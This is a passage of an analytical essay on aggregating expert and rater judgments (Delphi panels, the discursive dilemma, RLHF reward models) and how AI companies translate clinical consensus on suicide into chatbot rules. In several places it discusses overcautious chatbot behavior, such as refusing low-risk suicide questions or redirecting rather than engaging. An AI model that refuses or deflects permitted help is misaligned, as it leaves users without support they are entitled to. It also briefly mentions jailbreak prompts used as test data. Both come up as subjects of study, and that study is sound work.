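List and Pettit proved that this extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of judgments that includes whatever follows from them if it accepts any combination of consistent individual views, gives every member the same weight and treats every statement in the same way. The proof also covers two-thirds majorities and similar thresholds. Kenneth Arrow had earlier proved a related theorem about combining people's rankings. List and Pettit (2004) compare the two results in a follow-up also titled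 *Aggregating sets of judgments*.

A group can avoid the dilemma only by giving something up. One way is to discuss the question until opinions are less scattered. Members can still disagree, as long as they can line up so that, on every statement, those who accept it are all at one end. With an odd number of members, the majority then always shares the views of the person in the middle. Clinicians might line up this way if they differed only in how cautious they were. But Jafari's three psychiatrists gave priority to safety, engagement and culture respectively, and it isn't obvious who would stand in the middle.

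The second way is to give up equal votes and let someone decide, as the steering committee does in the Torres Strait protocol. The third way is to vote only on the reasons and derive the rule from them. This suits a behavior specification quite well, because the company could put the factual reasons to the people best placed to judge them and change the rule if a trial later refuted one. But it might have to adopt a rule that most of the panel opposes, as in the table, or that everyone opposes, as in the case of the three employees. Whoever lists the reasons also has a lot of influence, since adding "It is acceptable for a machine to raise the subject" could reverse the result.

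Readers can't tell from a published total whether a panel has run into the dilemma. The panels in Argentina and Chile voted against asking about a suicide plan, even though they accepted that asking doesn't make suicide more likely. This may be an example of the dilemma, but many panelists probably also doubted an untrained helper's skill. Only their individual answers, including those about the helper's skill, could show whether the dilemma occurred.

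### China's two rules about dangerous objects

The Chinese panel adopted two instructions that conflict as written, both for helping a suicidal person who has the means to carry out a plan, such as pesticide. Under one, the helper should ask the person's permission to take the means away, while under the other, the helper should do so without permission.

In the first round, 54 of the 56 panelists (96.4%) endorsed seeking permission. The instruction to act without permission came from panelists' own comments, and 39 of the 41 people who took part in the second round (95.1%) endorsed it. All 41 had also voted in the first round, and at most two of them had not endorsed seeking permission, so at least 37 endorsed both instructions.

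The discursive dilemma, in which consistent individual judgments combine into an inconsistent group judgment, therefore can't explain the conflict. About nine in ten of the second-round panelists endorsed both of the conflicting instructions, and even a 95% threshold would have kept both.

The problem came from rating the items one at a time. Panelists rated how important each item was, and someone can reasonably think that asking permission and removing the pesticide are both important. Nobody had to say what the helper should do if the person refuses. The panel had also adopted the permission item in the first round, so panelists didn't vote on it again when the new item appeared. They could add the new item but not replace or amend the old one.

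Most of them may have meant that the helper should ask first, then take the objects even if the person refuses. But 85.7% had also endorsed calling a mental health center or a hotline for advice if the person refuses. It is unclear whether the helper should call before taking the objects, afterward, or instead.

Lu and colleagues noticed the tension and recommend that training courses teach these items together. They suggest two reasons why acting without permission had support. One is a common Chinese saying that human life is worth more than anything, and the other is that many suicide attempts in China are impulsive, so removing the means quickly could save a life. They also warn that taking something from a desperate person could endanger the helper.

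A chatbot can't take anything away, but it may have to advise a woman who writes that her brother has hidden pills in his room. If a specification contained both instructions, the chatbot's answer could depend on which one her wording resembled. A company could avoid this by asking the panel about a sequence of events. If the brother refuses to hand over the pills, should his sister call someone, take them anyway or stay with him? Does the answer change if he says he will kill himself tonight? Such questions take longer to answer than a list of single items, so the panel could cover fewer subjects.

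### Who sets the threshold

In the studies that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed, the threshold for consensus ranged from 40% to 100% agreement, with a median of 75%. The most common thresholds were 70%, used in 87 studies, and 80%, used in 67. *Core outcome sets for use in effectiveness trials*, a protocol for choosing what to measure in research on bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, describes its cutoffs as "somewhat arbitrary and subjective". The researchers set the cutoffs in advance so that they couldn't adjust them to suit the results.

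In a small panel, the real threshold can be higher than the official one because votes are whole numbers. In *Expert Consensus on the Nutrition Care Process in Guatemalan Hospitals*, a 70% threshold meant 12 of 16 panel members (75%) in the first round and 8 of 11 (73%) in the second. With 11 members, each vote is worth about nine percentage points.

The rating scale can matter as much as the threshold. Lange, Kopkow and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of different rating scales for the use in Delphi studies*, had 87 German patients who were waiting for a knee replacement rate the same 19 treatment goals on three different scales. The researchers counted the patients who chose "main goal" on the three-point scale, "very important" on the five-point scale, or 7 to 9 on the nine-point scale. The number of goals that passed in the first survey depended on both the scale and the threshold:

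| Threshold | Three-point scale | Five-point scale | Nine-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 16 | 14 | 18 |
| 70% | 15 | 9 | 16 |
| 75% | 14 | 6 | 15 |
| 80% | 11 | 1 | 15 |
| 90% | 4 | 0 | 11 |

At an 80% threshold, the same patients reached consensus on 15 goals with a nine-point scale but on only one with a five-point scale. Much of the difference must come from how many answers count as support, which is three of the nine points but only one of the five. The suicide first aid studies use a five-point scale and count both "essential" and "important" as support. Their guidelines would have been shorter if they had counted only "essential".

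The patients filled in the questionnaire again within two weeks, without feedback on the others' answers. Even so, 12% of ratings changed on the three-point scale, 25% on the five-point scale and 32% on the nine-point scale. Some of the changes between rounds of a Delphi process are probably due to this kind of wavering rather than persuasion.

Such wavering increases the number of items that reach consensus under the usual Delphi procedure, because items that pass are kept and only near misses get another vote. On the five-point scale, six goals passed the 75% threshold in the first survey and seven in the second. If Lange and colleagues had kept the first six and held a second vote only on goals between 70% and 75%, eight would have passed. Part of the increase from six to eight came from a general rise in ratings, but the procedure would also have kept one of the first six goals that fell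 below 75% in the second survey.

Researchers can also change the threshold between rounds. In Brazil, the cut from 80% to 75% meant that an item needed votes from 30 of the 40 remaining panelists instead of 32. Requena and colleagues say they lowered it to include enough new, culturally appropriate statements. Items that panelists suggested had only one chance to pass, while the English-language items could have two, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But the lower threshold also applied to the 38 English items up for a second vote, 21 of which passed. Holding a second vote on new items that just missed 80% would have addressed the disadvantage more directly.

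A threshold that researchers choose to get a certain kind of result is harder to trust, even if their aim is good. Grant, Booth and Khodyakov (2018), in *Lack of preregistered analysis plans allows unacceptable data mining*, argue that researchers who don't register their plans in advance can report consensus selectively. Following a plan strictly can also cause problems. In *Developing a Set of Key Principles for Care Planning*, the researchers had planned to revise only statements that missed a 75% threshold, but the panelists' comments showed that some statements that met it also needed changes, so the researchers departed from the plan and explained why. In *Prioritising measures and interventions to strengthen research reproducibility*, a final panel discussed items just below the threshold to avoid excluding important ones. Both decisions seem sensible, and readers can judge them because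 the researchers disclosed them.

Raising the threshold, like giving every panel a veto, mostly removes the items that people disagree about, and those are often the ones on which a developer needs advice. This is a drawback even for a subject like suicide, where a higher threshold might seem safest. The Brazilian panel, for example, rejected the question about a suicide plan but adopted an item against mocking a suicidal person, which chatbot developers don't need a panel to tell them.

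### What training does with hidden disagreement

A company that trains a model from human feedback uses an aggregation rule even if it never chooses one. The standard method for training a scoring model on raters' comparisons assumes that each reply *a* has a single score *u*(*a*), and that the probability of a rater preferring *a* to *b* is

P(*a* over *b*) = e^*u*(*a*) / (e^*u*(*a*) + e^*u*(*b*)).

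The probability is 50% if the scores are equal and 73% if *a* scores one point higher. The formula treats every disagreement as random variation around one shared opinion, and it cannot represent a rater who puts safety first or one who cares most about engagement.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied hidden context, their term for differences between raters that the data don't record. They proved that when raters differ in this way, the scoring model ranks replies by Borda count, the method Bolpagni and colleagues used explicitly to rank kinds of distress. A reply's Borda count here is the average share of raters who prefer it to each of the other replies. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs and a scoring model that can assign any score, so real training will follow the Borda count only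 approximately.

In an invented example, 100 clinicians rank three replies to the sample message. One asks about suicide, one offers a crisis line without asking, and one only expresses sympathy. Sixty clinicians rank asking first, the crisis line second, and sympathy last. The other 40 rank the crisis line first, sympathy second, and asking last.

| Reply | Preferred to the other replies by | Average |
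|---|---|---|
| Asks about suicide | 60% (crisis line), 60% (sympathy) | 60% |
| Offers a crisis line | 40% (asking), 100% (sympathy) | 70% |
| Only expresses sympathy | 40% (asking), 0% (crisis line) | 20% |

The scoring model would rate the crisis line highest, although 60 of the 100 clinicians think asking is best. If the company had left out the sympathetic reply, asking would have won by 60 to 40. Including the sympathetic reply, which no clinician considers best, therefore changes which of the other two the model learns to give.

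The crisis line is a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last and 40 clinicians rank asking last. But the company got that compromise because of the replies it happened to include, not because it decided to look for one.

The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60 clinicians claimed that sympathy was better than a crisis line, the crisis line's average would fall to 40% and asking would win with 60%. The model would also learn to rank sympathy alone above a crisis line, though nobody believes it is better. Two of Bolpagni and Gabrielli's experts admitted to marking items down for a similar reason.

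Comparisons also don't record how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe an imaginary chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would slightly prefer not to hear about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. A minority badly need the information. Because most comparisons favor answers that leave the grants out, the chatbot learns to mention them less.

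The same could happen with the sample message. Suppose 80 of 100 raters imagine an exhausted parent and rate plain comfort 8 out of 10 and a question about suicide 7. The other 20 imagine someone in danger and rate comfort 1 and the question 9. The question averages 7.4 and comfort averages 6.6. But if the company asks only which reply is better, comfort wins by 80 to 20.

Collecting more comparisons wouldn't solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average ratings from comparisons alone. However, if random errors affect every reply independently and in the same way, the standard method generally ranks replies in the same order as their average ratings would. Training can therefore tolerate accidental misclicks, but it may not handle differences in what clinicians want.

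Outsiders often can't tell how much the people whose ratings trained a model disagreed. Jafari and colleagues cite a review that found no figures for rater agreement in most of the major papers on training from human feedback.

### Ways to keep the disagreement

A company can keep this information by storing every rating instead of only the average. Lamparth and colleagues did this for ambiguous psychiatric cases, and Jafari and colleagues recommend methods that learn from disagreement. The main drawback is that this takes more clinicians, because a small group can agree by chance. If a profession is evenly split on a question, three randomly chosen members will all give the same answer a quarter of the time, while ten will do so about once in 500 times.

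Siththaranjan and colleagues built a scoring model that predicts a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score. They tested it on data in which half of the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, with no labels to show which was which. They then used pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary scoring model scored the harmful reply higher in 25% of the pairs. The best version of the new model did so in 13%, and it was nearly as good at recognizing helpful replies (66% against 68%).

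That improvement came from judging each reply cautiously, by a score near the bottom of its predicted range, so that a reply that did badly on either standard lost. When the researchers ranked replies by the ordinary method, the same version ranked the harmful reply higher in 32% of pairs, a worse result than the ordinary model's.

Caution is harder to define in a conversation about suicide than in a jailbreak attempt. Refusing a jailbreak is usually safe, but with the sample message, both asking about suicide and not asking could hurt someone. A model that avoids whatever any clinician strongly dislikes will probably settle on a kind sentence and a phone number, which some users will find dismissive. A high threshold produces the same preference for uncontroversial replies. Before a company tells a model to be cautious where experts are split, it has to say which harm it most wants to avoid.

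In 2022 Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed another approach, jury learning, with online abuse as their main example. A model learns to predict how each individual rater would judge a comment. The developer then decides the makeup of a jury, such as how many women or Black people it includes, and the system combines the predicted votes of jurors who match it. When practitioners chose the juries, the results differed from the ordinary classifier's in 14% of cases.

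A company could use this method to give former patients half the seats on questions about how a reply feels to the reader. That would at least make the choice of aggregation rule visible, though somebody would still have to defend it. But the jurors' votes are only predictions, which need plenty of data about each kind of person. Predictions about Brazilians with lived experience would mostly be guesses if they were based on the six on the Brazilian panel.

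Some disagreements disappear if the rule includes a condition, such as asking about a plan only once a user has said they are thinking about suicide. But five yes-or-no conditions create 32 situations, too many for clinicians to rate every reply in each one. A rule that depends on what the user has written is also safer than one that depends on their nationality, which invites the kind of assumption that Goel and colleagues found about immigrants.

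The easiest option is to publish the dissent. *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults*, a British Delphi study with an 85% threshold, reported the items that failed as areas of divergence. Courts also publish minority opinions, which later judges sometimes adopt. A published dissent gives the model no instructions, but it shows the people who revise the specification where to look first. It is most useful if it includes the dissenters' reasons as well as their number.

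### The model still has to do one thing

A chart of expert opinion doesn't help a user in despair, who will get only one reply. The model could match the invented panel of 100 clinicians by asking about suicide in 60% of cases and offering a crisis line in the other 40%, but no clinician on that panel recommended choosing between them at random.

But the reply is only one step in a conversation, so some of the clinicians who object to opening with a question about suicide may accept it as the second message. The model can also leave part of the decision to the user, for example by asking whether they would like the number of a crisis line. Neither approach works for every dispute. For example, if clinicians disagree about whether to alert a relative without the user's consent, there is no intermediate option for the model to take.

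The company has to choose in such cases, but it can keep the individual votes afterward. It can also pick the aggregation rule before it sees the votes and explain why it would, for example, give each country a veto rather than pool the votes. Publishing the counts lets other people apply a different rule. If the company in the first example announced only that experts had reached 82% consensus, a developer in Country Z would not learn that eight of the 20 clinicians there had not endorsed the item.

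## How agreed statements become model behavior

The items that panels adopt are advice for human helpers. To make a chatbot follow an item, a company has to turn it into an instruction, illustrate it with sample replies, write a rubric, build an automated grader and train the model. AI companies' published instructions don't agree on the item "ask directly about suicidal thoughts", even though the Chinese and Indigenous Australian panels adopted it and trials so far have found no harm from asking.

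### From an item to an instruction

A neighbor who consults first aid guidelines already suspects that something is wrong. A chatbot has no such starting point, so its instruction has to state which messages should prompt the question. "My family would be better off without me" probably should, and "this exam is killing me" shouldn't. The instruction also has to cover what comes next. A usable version might read:

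> If a user hints at a wish to die but doesn't mention suicide, respond to what they said, then ask in plain words whether they are thinking about suicide. If they say yes, ask whether they are in immediate danger and offer a crisis line. If they say no, continue the conversation, and ask again only if new signs appear.

The panels voted on parts of this, but not on the trigger, the order or what to do if the answer is no. Employees would have to supply those, and a 95% endorsement rate for the original item does not support their additions.

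In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI illustrates its rule with a reply to an openly suicidal user. The reply offers sympathy and lists two crisis services in case the user is thinking about harming themselves, although the user has just said so. OpenAI also gives three examples of bad replies, in which the model says it isn't a therapist and gives a phone number, insists that life has much to offer, or changes the subject. A data labeler who learned the rule from these examples would learn that a reply should be warm and continue the conversation, but not that it should find out how close the user is to acting.

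Anthropic has taken two positions on whether its models should ask users about their safety. Its *System Card* (2026), a September report on tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, lists as an improvement that the model asks users directly about suicidal thoughts more often than its predecessor did. But *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), a November page with an Indonesian title and English instructions, contains a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation. The prompt tells Claude to "avoid asking safety assessment questions" if it suspects a mental health crisis, and to state its concern and offer resources instead.

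The two positions may be compatible if "safety assessment" means a clinician's checklist about plans, means and timing, because a model could then still ask one plain question about suicidal thoughts. That reading would put Claude close to the Brazilian panel, which didn't endorse asking about a plan. But such checklists usually begin with the plain question, so a model could just as reasonably conclude that it mustn't ask at all.

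Panels wanted first aid helpers to find out whether a suicidal person has the means to carry out a plan, and some wanted them to remove dangerous objects. In the same prompt, Anthropic instructs Claude not to name any method to a suicidal user, even when telling them what to put out of reach, because the mention might trigger them. Claude therefore can't ask for the pills, as a neighbor could, and can only refer to anything the user might use to hurt themselves. This precaution is defensible with a stranger, but it makes the advice vaguer and departs from what the panels endorsed.

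### What sample replies, rubrics and graders leave out

Clinicians can use sample replies to show what is hard to put into an instruction, such as how to bring up suicide without sounding like a form. However, a model learns everything the samples have in common, including habits the clinicians didn't mean to teach. If ten psychiatrists each begin with an apology and end by asking about suicide, the model may learn the apology as thoroughly as the question. Both approved replies in OpenAI's section on mental health begin with "I'm sorry" or "I'm really sorry", and Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found formulaic replies in all five models they tested.

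Suppose a rubric awards one mark for asking about suicide. "Are you thinking about suicide?" earns the mark, but so might "You're not thinking of doing anything silly, are you?", which invites the user to say no. A stricter rubric could specify acceptable wording, but its writer would then be deciding what counts as a direct question in every language. Timing is also difficult to score, because a rubric for single replies can't reward a model for waiting to ask until the third message, when the user has described their week.

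Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues chose their automated grader by comparing its scores with experts' scores on a sample of replies. One of their two measures was how often the scores were within a point of each other on the five-point scale. This is enough to check whether a grader can tell a harmful reply from an excellent one. But if a reply should lose one point for leaving out the question, a grader that never deducts that point could still agree perfectly with the experts by this measure. The other measure, the average gap between the scores, would reflect the error, but only as a fraction of a point.

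During a conversation, instructions unrelated to suicide can also delay the question. Anthropic tells Claude Opus 5 to avoid asking more than one question per response. If the model uses that question to ask why the user is so tired, it has to wait until its next reply to ask about suicide, and the user may have left the conversation by then.

### OpenAI's work with clinicians

In October 2025, OpenAI described how it had retrained ChatGPT's default model to handle distress. It follows five steps:

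1. Define the problem by mapping the types of potential harm.
2. Begin to measure it with test conversations, data from real use and user research.
3. Review the definitions and policies with outside experts in mental health and safety.
4. Retrain the model and change the product to reduce the harm.
5. Measure again, and repeat where necessary.

OpenAI writes detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe the features of sensitive conversations and what ideal and undesired replies look like. The company uses them both to teach the model and to track its performance. An error in a taxonomy would therefore be hard to notice, because the model would learn it and the grader would reward it.

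The clinicians came from OpenAI's Global Physician Network, a pool of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practiced in 60 countries. More than 170 of them (psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners) did at least one of four tasks, which were writing ideal responses, analyzing model responses clinically, rating the safety of responses from different models, and giving general advice on the approach. OpenAI didn't report how many did each task. The figure of 60 countries is for the whole pool, so the 170 may have practiced in fewer.

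Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 responses from the new GPT-5 and older models. OpenAI also used automated graders on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area and estimated the change in real traffic:

| Area | Undesired responses, by clinicians' ratings | Responses rated | Automated compliance score | Noncompliant responses in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | down 39% | 677 | 27% to 92% | down 65% |
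| Suicide and self-harm | down 52% | 630 | 77% to 91% | down 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | down 42% | 507 | 50% to 97% | down about 80% |

All three kinds of evidence indicate that the model improved, but they use different baselines. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other columns compare it with the GPT-5 of August 2025. The automated scores imply that failures fell by 89% for severe symptoms, 61% for suicide and 94% for emotional reliance. Responses about suicide therefore improved least by the automated scores but most by the clinicians' ratings. The different baselines may explain this, since OpenAI had worked on suicide for longer and the August model already handled it fairly well. The automated graders may also reward something other than what clinicians value. Clinicians' ratings of the August model would help settle the question, but OpenAI didn't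 publish any.

The starting scores also make the gains look larger than they were. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built its new tests, which cover severe symptoms and emotional reliance, around cases that its existing models handled badly. A model can answer the same message well one day and badly the next, so some of those failures were probably due to chance. Even an unchanged model might have scored somewhat above 27% on a second set of equally hard conversations, though this can't account for a rise to 92%.

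The grading standard is a more serious problem for the item about suicidal thoughts. In the addendum, OpenAI calls its main measure "not_unsafe", and a response passes if it contains nothing that company policy disallows. The scores for severe symptoms (0.273 and 0.926) and emotional reliance (0.507 and 0.976) appear to be the ones in the table, where OpenAI describes them as compliance with desired behavior, which is a different standard. The addendum has two separate tests for self-harm, on which the new model scored 0.933 and 0.890. A reply with some sympathy, a hotline number and no question would presumably pass both.

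OpenAI didn't publish the full taxonomies, so outsiders can't check whether failing to ask counts against a response. It also didn't explain how many clinicians rated each response, which of their suggestions it turned down, or how it settled disagreements, although its clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. The clinicians' column lists percentages without the underlying rates, so a 52% fall could be from 40 bad responses in 100 to 19, or from 4 to 2.

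OpenAI described no fixed panel, no repeated rounds with feedback and no consensus threshold, so this was not a Delphi process, and OpenAI didn't claim that it was. The program is therefore not evidence that 170 experts agreed on any particular rule. Outside experts formally join at the third step, after the company has drafted its definitions, whereas the panels in Brazil, Argentina and Chile could add their own items. OpenAI also describes no role for people with lived experience.

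The program has two advantages over a Delphi panel. Clinicians judged actual replies, including ones that sounded fine in principle but went wrong in practice, and OpenAI could check whether their advice had changed the model. OpenAI could easily add the missing part by putting the disputed lines of a taxonomy to an anonymous vote and publishing the counts.

OpenAI later asked psychiatrists and psychologists about more specific choices, including the design of safety notes, which carry warning signs from one conversation into the next. They helped decide when the system should write a note, how much of the earlier conversation matters, and how long the model should take it into account. By May 2026, safe responses in tests on suicide and self-harm had improved by 50% in long conversations and by 39% across separate ones, though OpenAI again did not give the underlying rates. The notes scored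 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some misstated what a user had said. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in severe cases where the danger is apparent only from context.

### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic said in December 2025 that it trains Claude for these conversations using human feedback and data based on its own idea of Claude's character. In-house experts advise on what the model should and shouldn't do. Anthropic also gets outside help from ThroughLine, which maintains a directory of crisis lines, and from the International Association for Suicide Prevention, which was bringing together clinicians, researchers and people who have had suicidal thoughts. Anthropic hasn't said in the system card what that group recommended, and the reviewers it mentions in the section on suicide are internal policy experts.

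Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the values the company wants Claude to have, is less like a list of panel items than OpenAI's Model Spec. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic generally prefers judgment to rules and uses distress as an example: a model taught always to recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the person, might come to care more about protecting itself than about helping them. This is a good argument against automatic referral. But relying on judgment also makes it harder for an outside clinician to tell whether Claude is following expert advice, because there is no single rule to check.

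Anthropic relies heavily on rules in the system prompt. In multi-turn tests on suicide and self-harm, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 responded appropriately in 60% of conversations without the prompt (±14 points) and 94% with it (±7 points). On single messages, it gave a harmless response more than 99% of the time with or without the prompt. The 60% figure matters because apps that other companies build on Claude don't automatically include Anthropic's prompt. Anthropic encourages developers to add comparable safeguards. Opus 4.5 scored 86% without a prompt in December 2025, but Anthropic revises these tests between releases, so the lower score doesn't show that Claude has become worse.

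A system prompt can be changed quickly. Testers noticed that Fable 5.1 sometimes acknowledged that self-harm can bring relief, so Anthropic added a sentence against this before launch. With the previous generation, Anthropic reported regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm and largely fixed them by updating the prompt. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compared the old and new versions and found that Anthropic had also removed a paragraph telling Claude not to encourage over-reliance and never to ask a user to keep talking. Breunig guesses that the old rule may have ended conversations too abruptly or reduced use of the product.

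That deletion affects one of the four decisions about the sample message: whether to keep talking. A Delphi guideline keeps its wording until somebody repeats the study, but a company can reverse a rule overnight. Users won't know of the change unless they compare versions, as Breunig did.

Outside testers can find problems that a company's own tests miss. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found that Claude offers crisis resources when users signal suicidal thoughts. However, Claude often misjudged whether to give information, listen or refer the user to someone else. The reviewers advised teenagers not to use it for emotional support. Anthropic, which makes Claude, restricts the app to adults.

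Google and Meta have leaned more toward redirection. Saltz and Leibowicz described Google's self-harm filter in Gemini, and Meta said in August 2025 that it was training its chatbots not to discuss suicide or self-harm with teenagers and to direct them to expert resources. With either approach, the question about suicidal thoughts is unlikely to come up.

Companies that adapt to local conditions mostly change which crisis services they list, and keep the same rules for the conversation itself across countries. OpenAI refers Americans to the 988 line, British users to Samaritans and everyone else to an international directory. Anthropic's app shows a banner with services from ThroughLine's network, which covers more than 170 countries.

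### What the law requires

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content that promotes suicide or self-harm, refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and publish details of the protocol. They must also use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" and, from July 2027, report the number of crisis referrals they make each year. New York has required companion chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services since November 2025. Whether a general-purpose chatbot counts as a companion under California's definition depends largely on whether it can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship.

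The Californian phrase applies to measuring suicidal thoughts, not to replying to them, and the law doesn't define which methods qualify. Clinicians mostly measure these thoughts by asking about them. The widely used Columbia scale, for example, consists of direct questions about wishes to die, plans and intentions. A company that tells its model not to ask such questions has to rely on software that infers risk from what users happen to type, and the evidence for the questionnaire doesn't necessarily apply to that software.

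The "Evidence-based Methods" section of Anthropic's published suicide and self-harm protocol lists in-house expertise, consultation with partners, evidence-based frameworks, good practice in the industry and observed use. It doesn't name a scale, a study or an error rate. The list may describe sound work, but a regulator couldn't use it to distinguish a well-tested method from the opinion of a few advisers.

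### Three designs for local differences

Advice to involve the family is the hardest to apply worldwide. Suppose a 19-year-old woman writes, "My brothers found out about my girlfriend. I can't stay here and I can't leave. I want it to be over." Panelists from her country wanted relatives to be told from the start, but her relatives are the people putting her in danger.

A company could use **one global rule**, with the same wording everywhere. Such a rule is easy to test and doesn't require the model to guess where anyone is from. But a rule to involve the family would be dangerous for her, and a rule never to mention family would deprive many other users of their best support. OpenAI's example reply, which suggests a friend, a family member or a counselor, is safer because she can ignore the suggestion of family. Anthropic's wording, a "trusted person", is safer still. Both leave her to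 work out that the advice doesn't mean her brothers, and neither helps if she trusts nobody.

The company could set a fixed minimum of the 18 items that eight panels shared, including the one on involving the person in decisions about who else will know, and then add what each country's panel wanted. This design makes the best use of the research, but in her case a local instruction to contact relatives would do harm. That instruction would be most likely to apply in countries where families have the most power over their members, which is where it could hurt her most. The shared item about involving her in the decision would protect her only if the company gave it priority over local additions. A list of items with endorsement rates doesn't establish that priority, as the two Chinese instructions on removing dangerous objects showed.

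The model could ask the user, "Is there anyone you'd feel safe telling about this?" She can answer that her aunt in another city knows, or that there is no one. The model can ask this without a theory about her culture, and the question works as well for a man in Ohio who is afraid of his father. It can still fail, because she may name her mother, who will tell the brothers, or one of the brothers may be reading her phone. Asking also takes up a message, so if she has already taken something, the model has to give emergency advice first.

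Asking a question can't help if a company alerts the family automatically. OpenAI has written separate principles for users under 18, and the American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft. OpenAI's rule for the model refers to parents or other trusted adults, who could include a teacher or an aunt. A notification that goes straight to a linked parent doesn't allow for that choice, so a 16-year-old in the same situation would be worse off than the 19-year-old.

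The designs work best together. The question should be part of the fixed minimum and come before any suggestion about relatives. Local panels could then supply facts that she can't easily find out herself, such as which helpline answers at night, whether it sends the police, and whether a shelter would take her. Anthropic's rule that Claude shouldn't make flat promises about a helpline's confidentiality also helps, because a false promise could expose her to her brothers.

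### Evidence that a rule works

A company can show that its model follows a rule without showing that the rule helps anyone. The Society for Digital Mental Health's *Responsible Integration of Generative AI and Large Language Models in Mental Health* (2026), based on an expert consultation, sets a higher standard for chatbots built for mental health. Developers should test them in controlled studies, show consistent results across diverse groups and over time, monitor them after release, and demonstrate a real benefit to patients. OpenAI's estimate of 65% fewer noncompliant responses in real traffic partly meets the monitoring standard, but it doesn't measure whether patients benefit.

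The most detailed evidence from real use concerns Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 20,000 Ash conversations from September and December 2025 whose users had agreed to research. An AI model searched the conversations for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and psychologists reviewed those it flagged that Ash's own detection software had missed. They found three cases involving self-harm in which the user received no crisis resources. They found no such cases involving suicide risk. The three cases were 0.38% of the conversations the AI model flagged, which implies that it flagged about 790.

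The six researchers, four of whom work for Ash's maker, describe the figure as a lower bound. Nobody reviewed the conversations that both the AI model and the detection software missed, and both are most likely to miss indirect messages like the sample. Psychologists also saw a December conversation only if the AI model flagged it in at least three of four runs, compared with one of four in September.

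Stamatis and colleagues also ran Ash through published safety tests. It failed much more often than in real use, and they conclude that such tests are a poor guide to real use. They may be right, but they tested the model without the detection software that protects real users. Both the messages and the safeguards differed between the tests and real use, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

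One of the tests was McBain's set of 30 questions about suicide. Ash answered 11% of them directly, and the GPT-5 models answered 54% to 68%. In their summary, the researchers count direct answers as enabling or harmful content, but the set includes questions that clinicians had rated as very low risk. The GPT-5 models answered all of those, and Ash answered about 5%. This way of counting makes a chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide statistics look safer than one that gives them.

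The main measure in the real conversations was whether users received crisis resources. A chatbot that gave everyone a phone number and never asked a question would get a perfect score on this measure. Anthropic tells users that studies consistently show crisis counseling reduces distress, but those studies are about people who made contact, not about how many people call after seeing a banner or how many close the app.

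Trials can measure how users fare. In 2025 Michael Heinz and colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults either to Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, or to a waiting list. Depression symptoms fell further in the Therabot group. This is evidence that the product as a whole helped, but it doesn't show which of the chatbot's rules helped or whether a general-purpose chatbot with the same rules would do as well.

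Companies could also learn more by describing what their models do before judging whether it is right. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) gave 41 models the same 19 cases, described as a clinician, a relative or the patient might describe them, and collected 35,055 answers. The researchers did not define correct answers because experts disagree. Many models advised clinicians as a consultant would and gave patients and relatives simpler, more hedged advice. Companies could use the same method to check whether a model that asks a son about suicide when he writes to it also tells his mother to ask him when she writes.

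A company could test how well the question works by randomly varying its wording. Some consenting users whose messages hint at suicide would get a direct question, and others a gentler one. The company could record whether they answer and whether they open a helpline page, then ask them a week later how they are. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in helpline visits from 10% to 12%, it would need about 3,800 people in each group, far fewer than the 40,000 needed for a trial that counts deaths. More than a million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so OpenAI could run the test separately in Portuguese and learn more about how Brazilians respond to the question than it could from a vote of 60 panelists.

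People in crisis are in a poor position to consent, so the company would have to ask ordinary users for permission in advance. An outside ethics board should be able to stop the test. Helpline visits are an ambiguous measure, since a clumsy question might frighten more people into clicking. The follow-up survey would help clarify why people clicked, but users who closed the chat as soon as they saw the question would be the least likely to respond to the survey.
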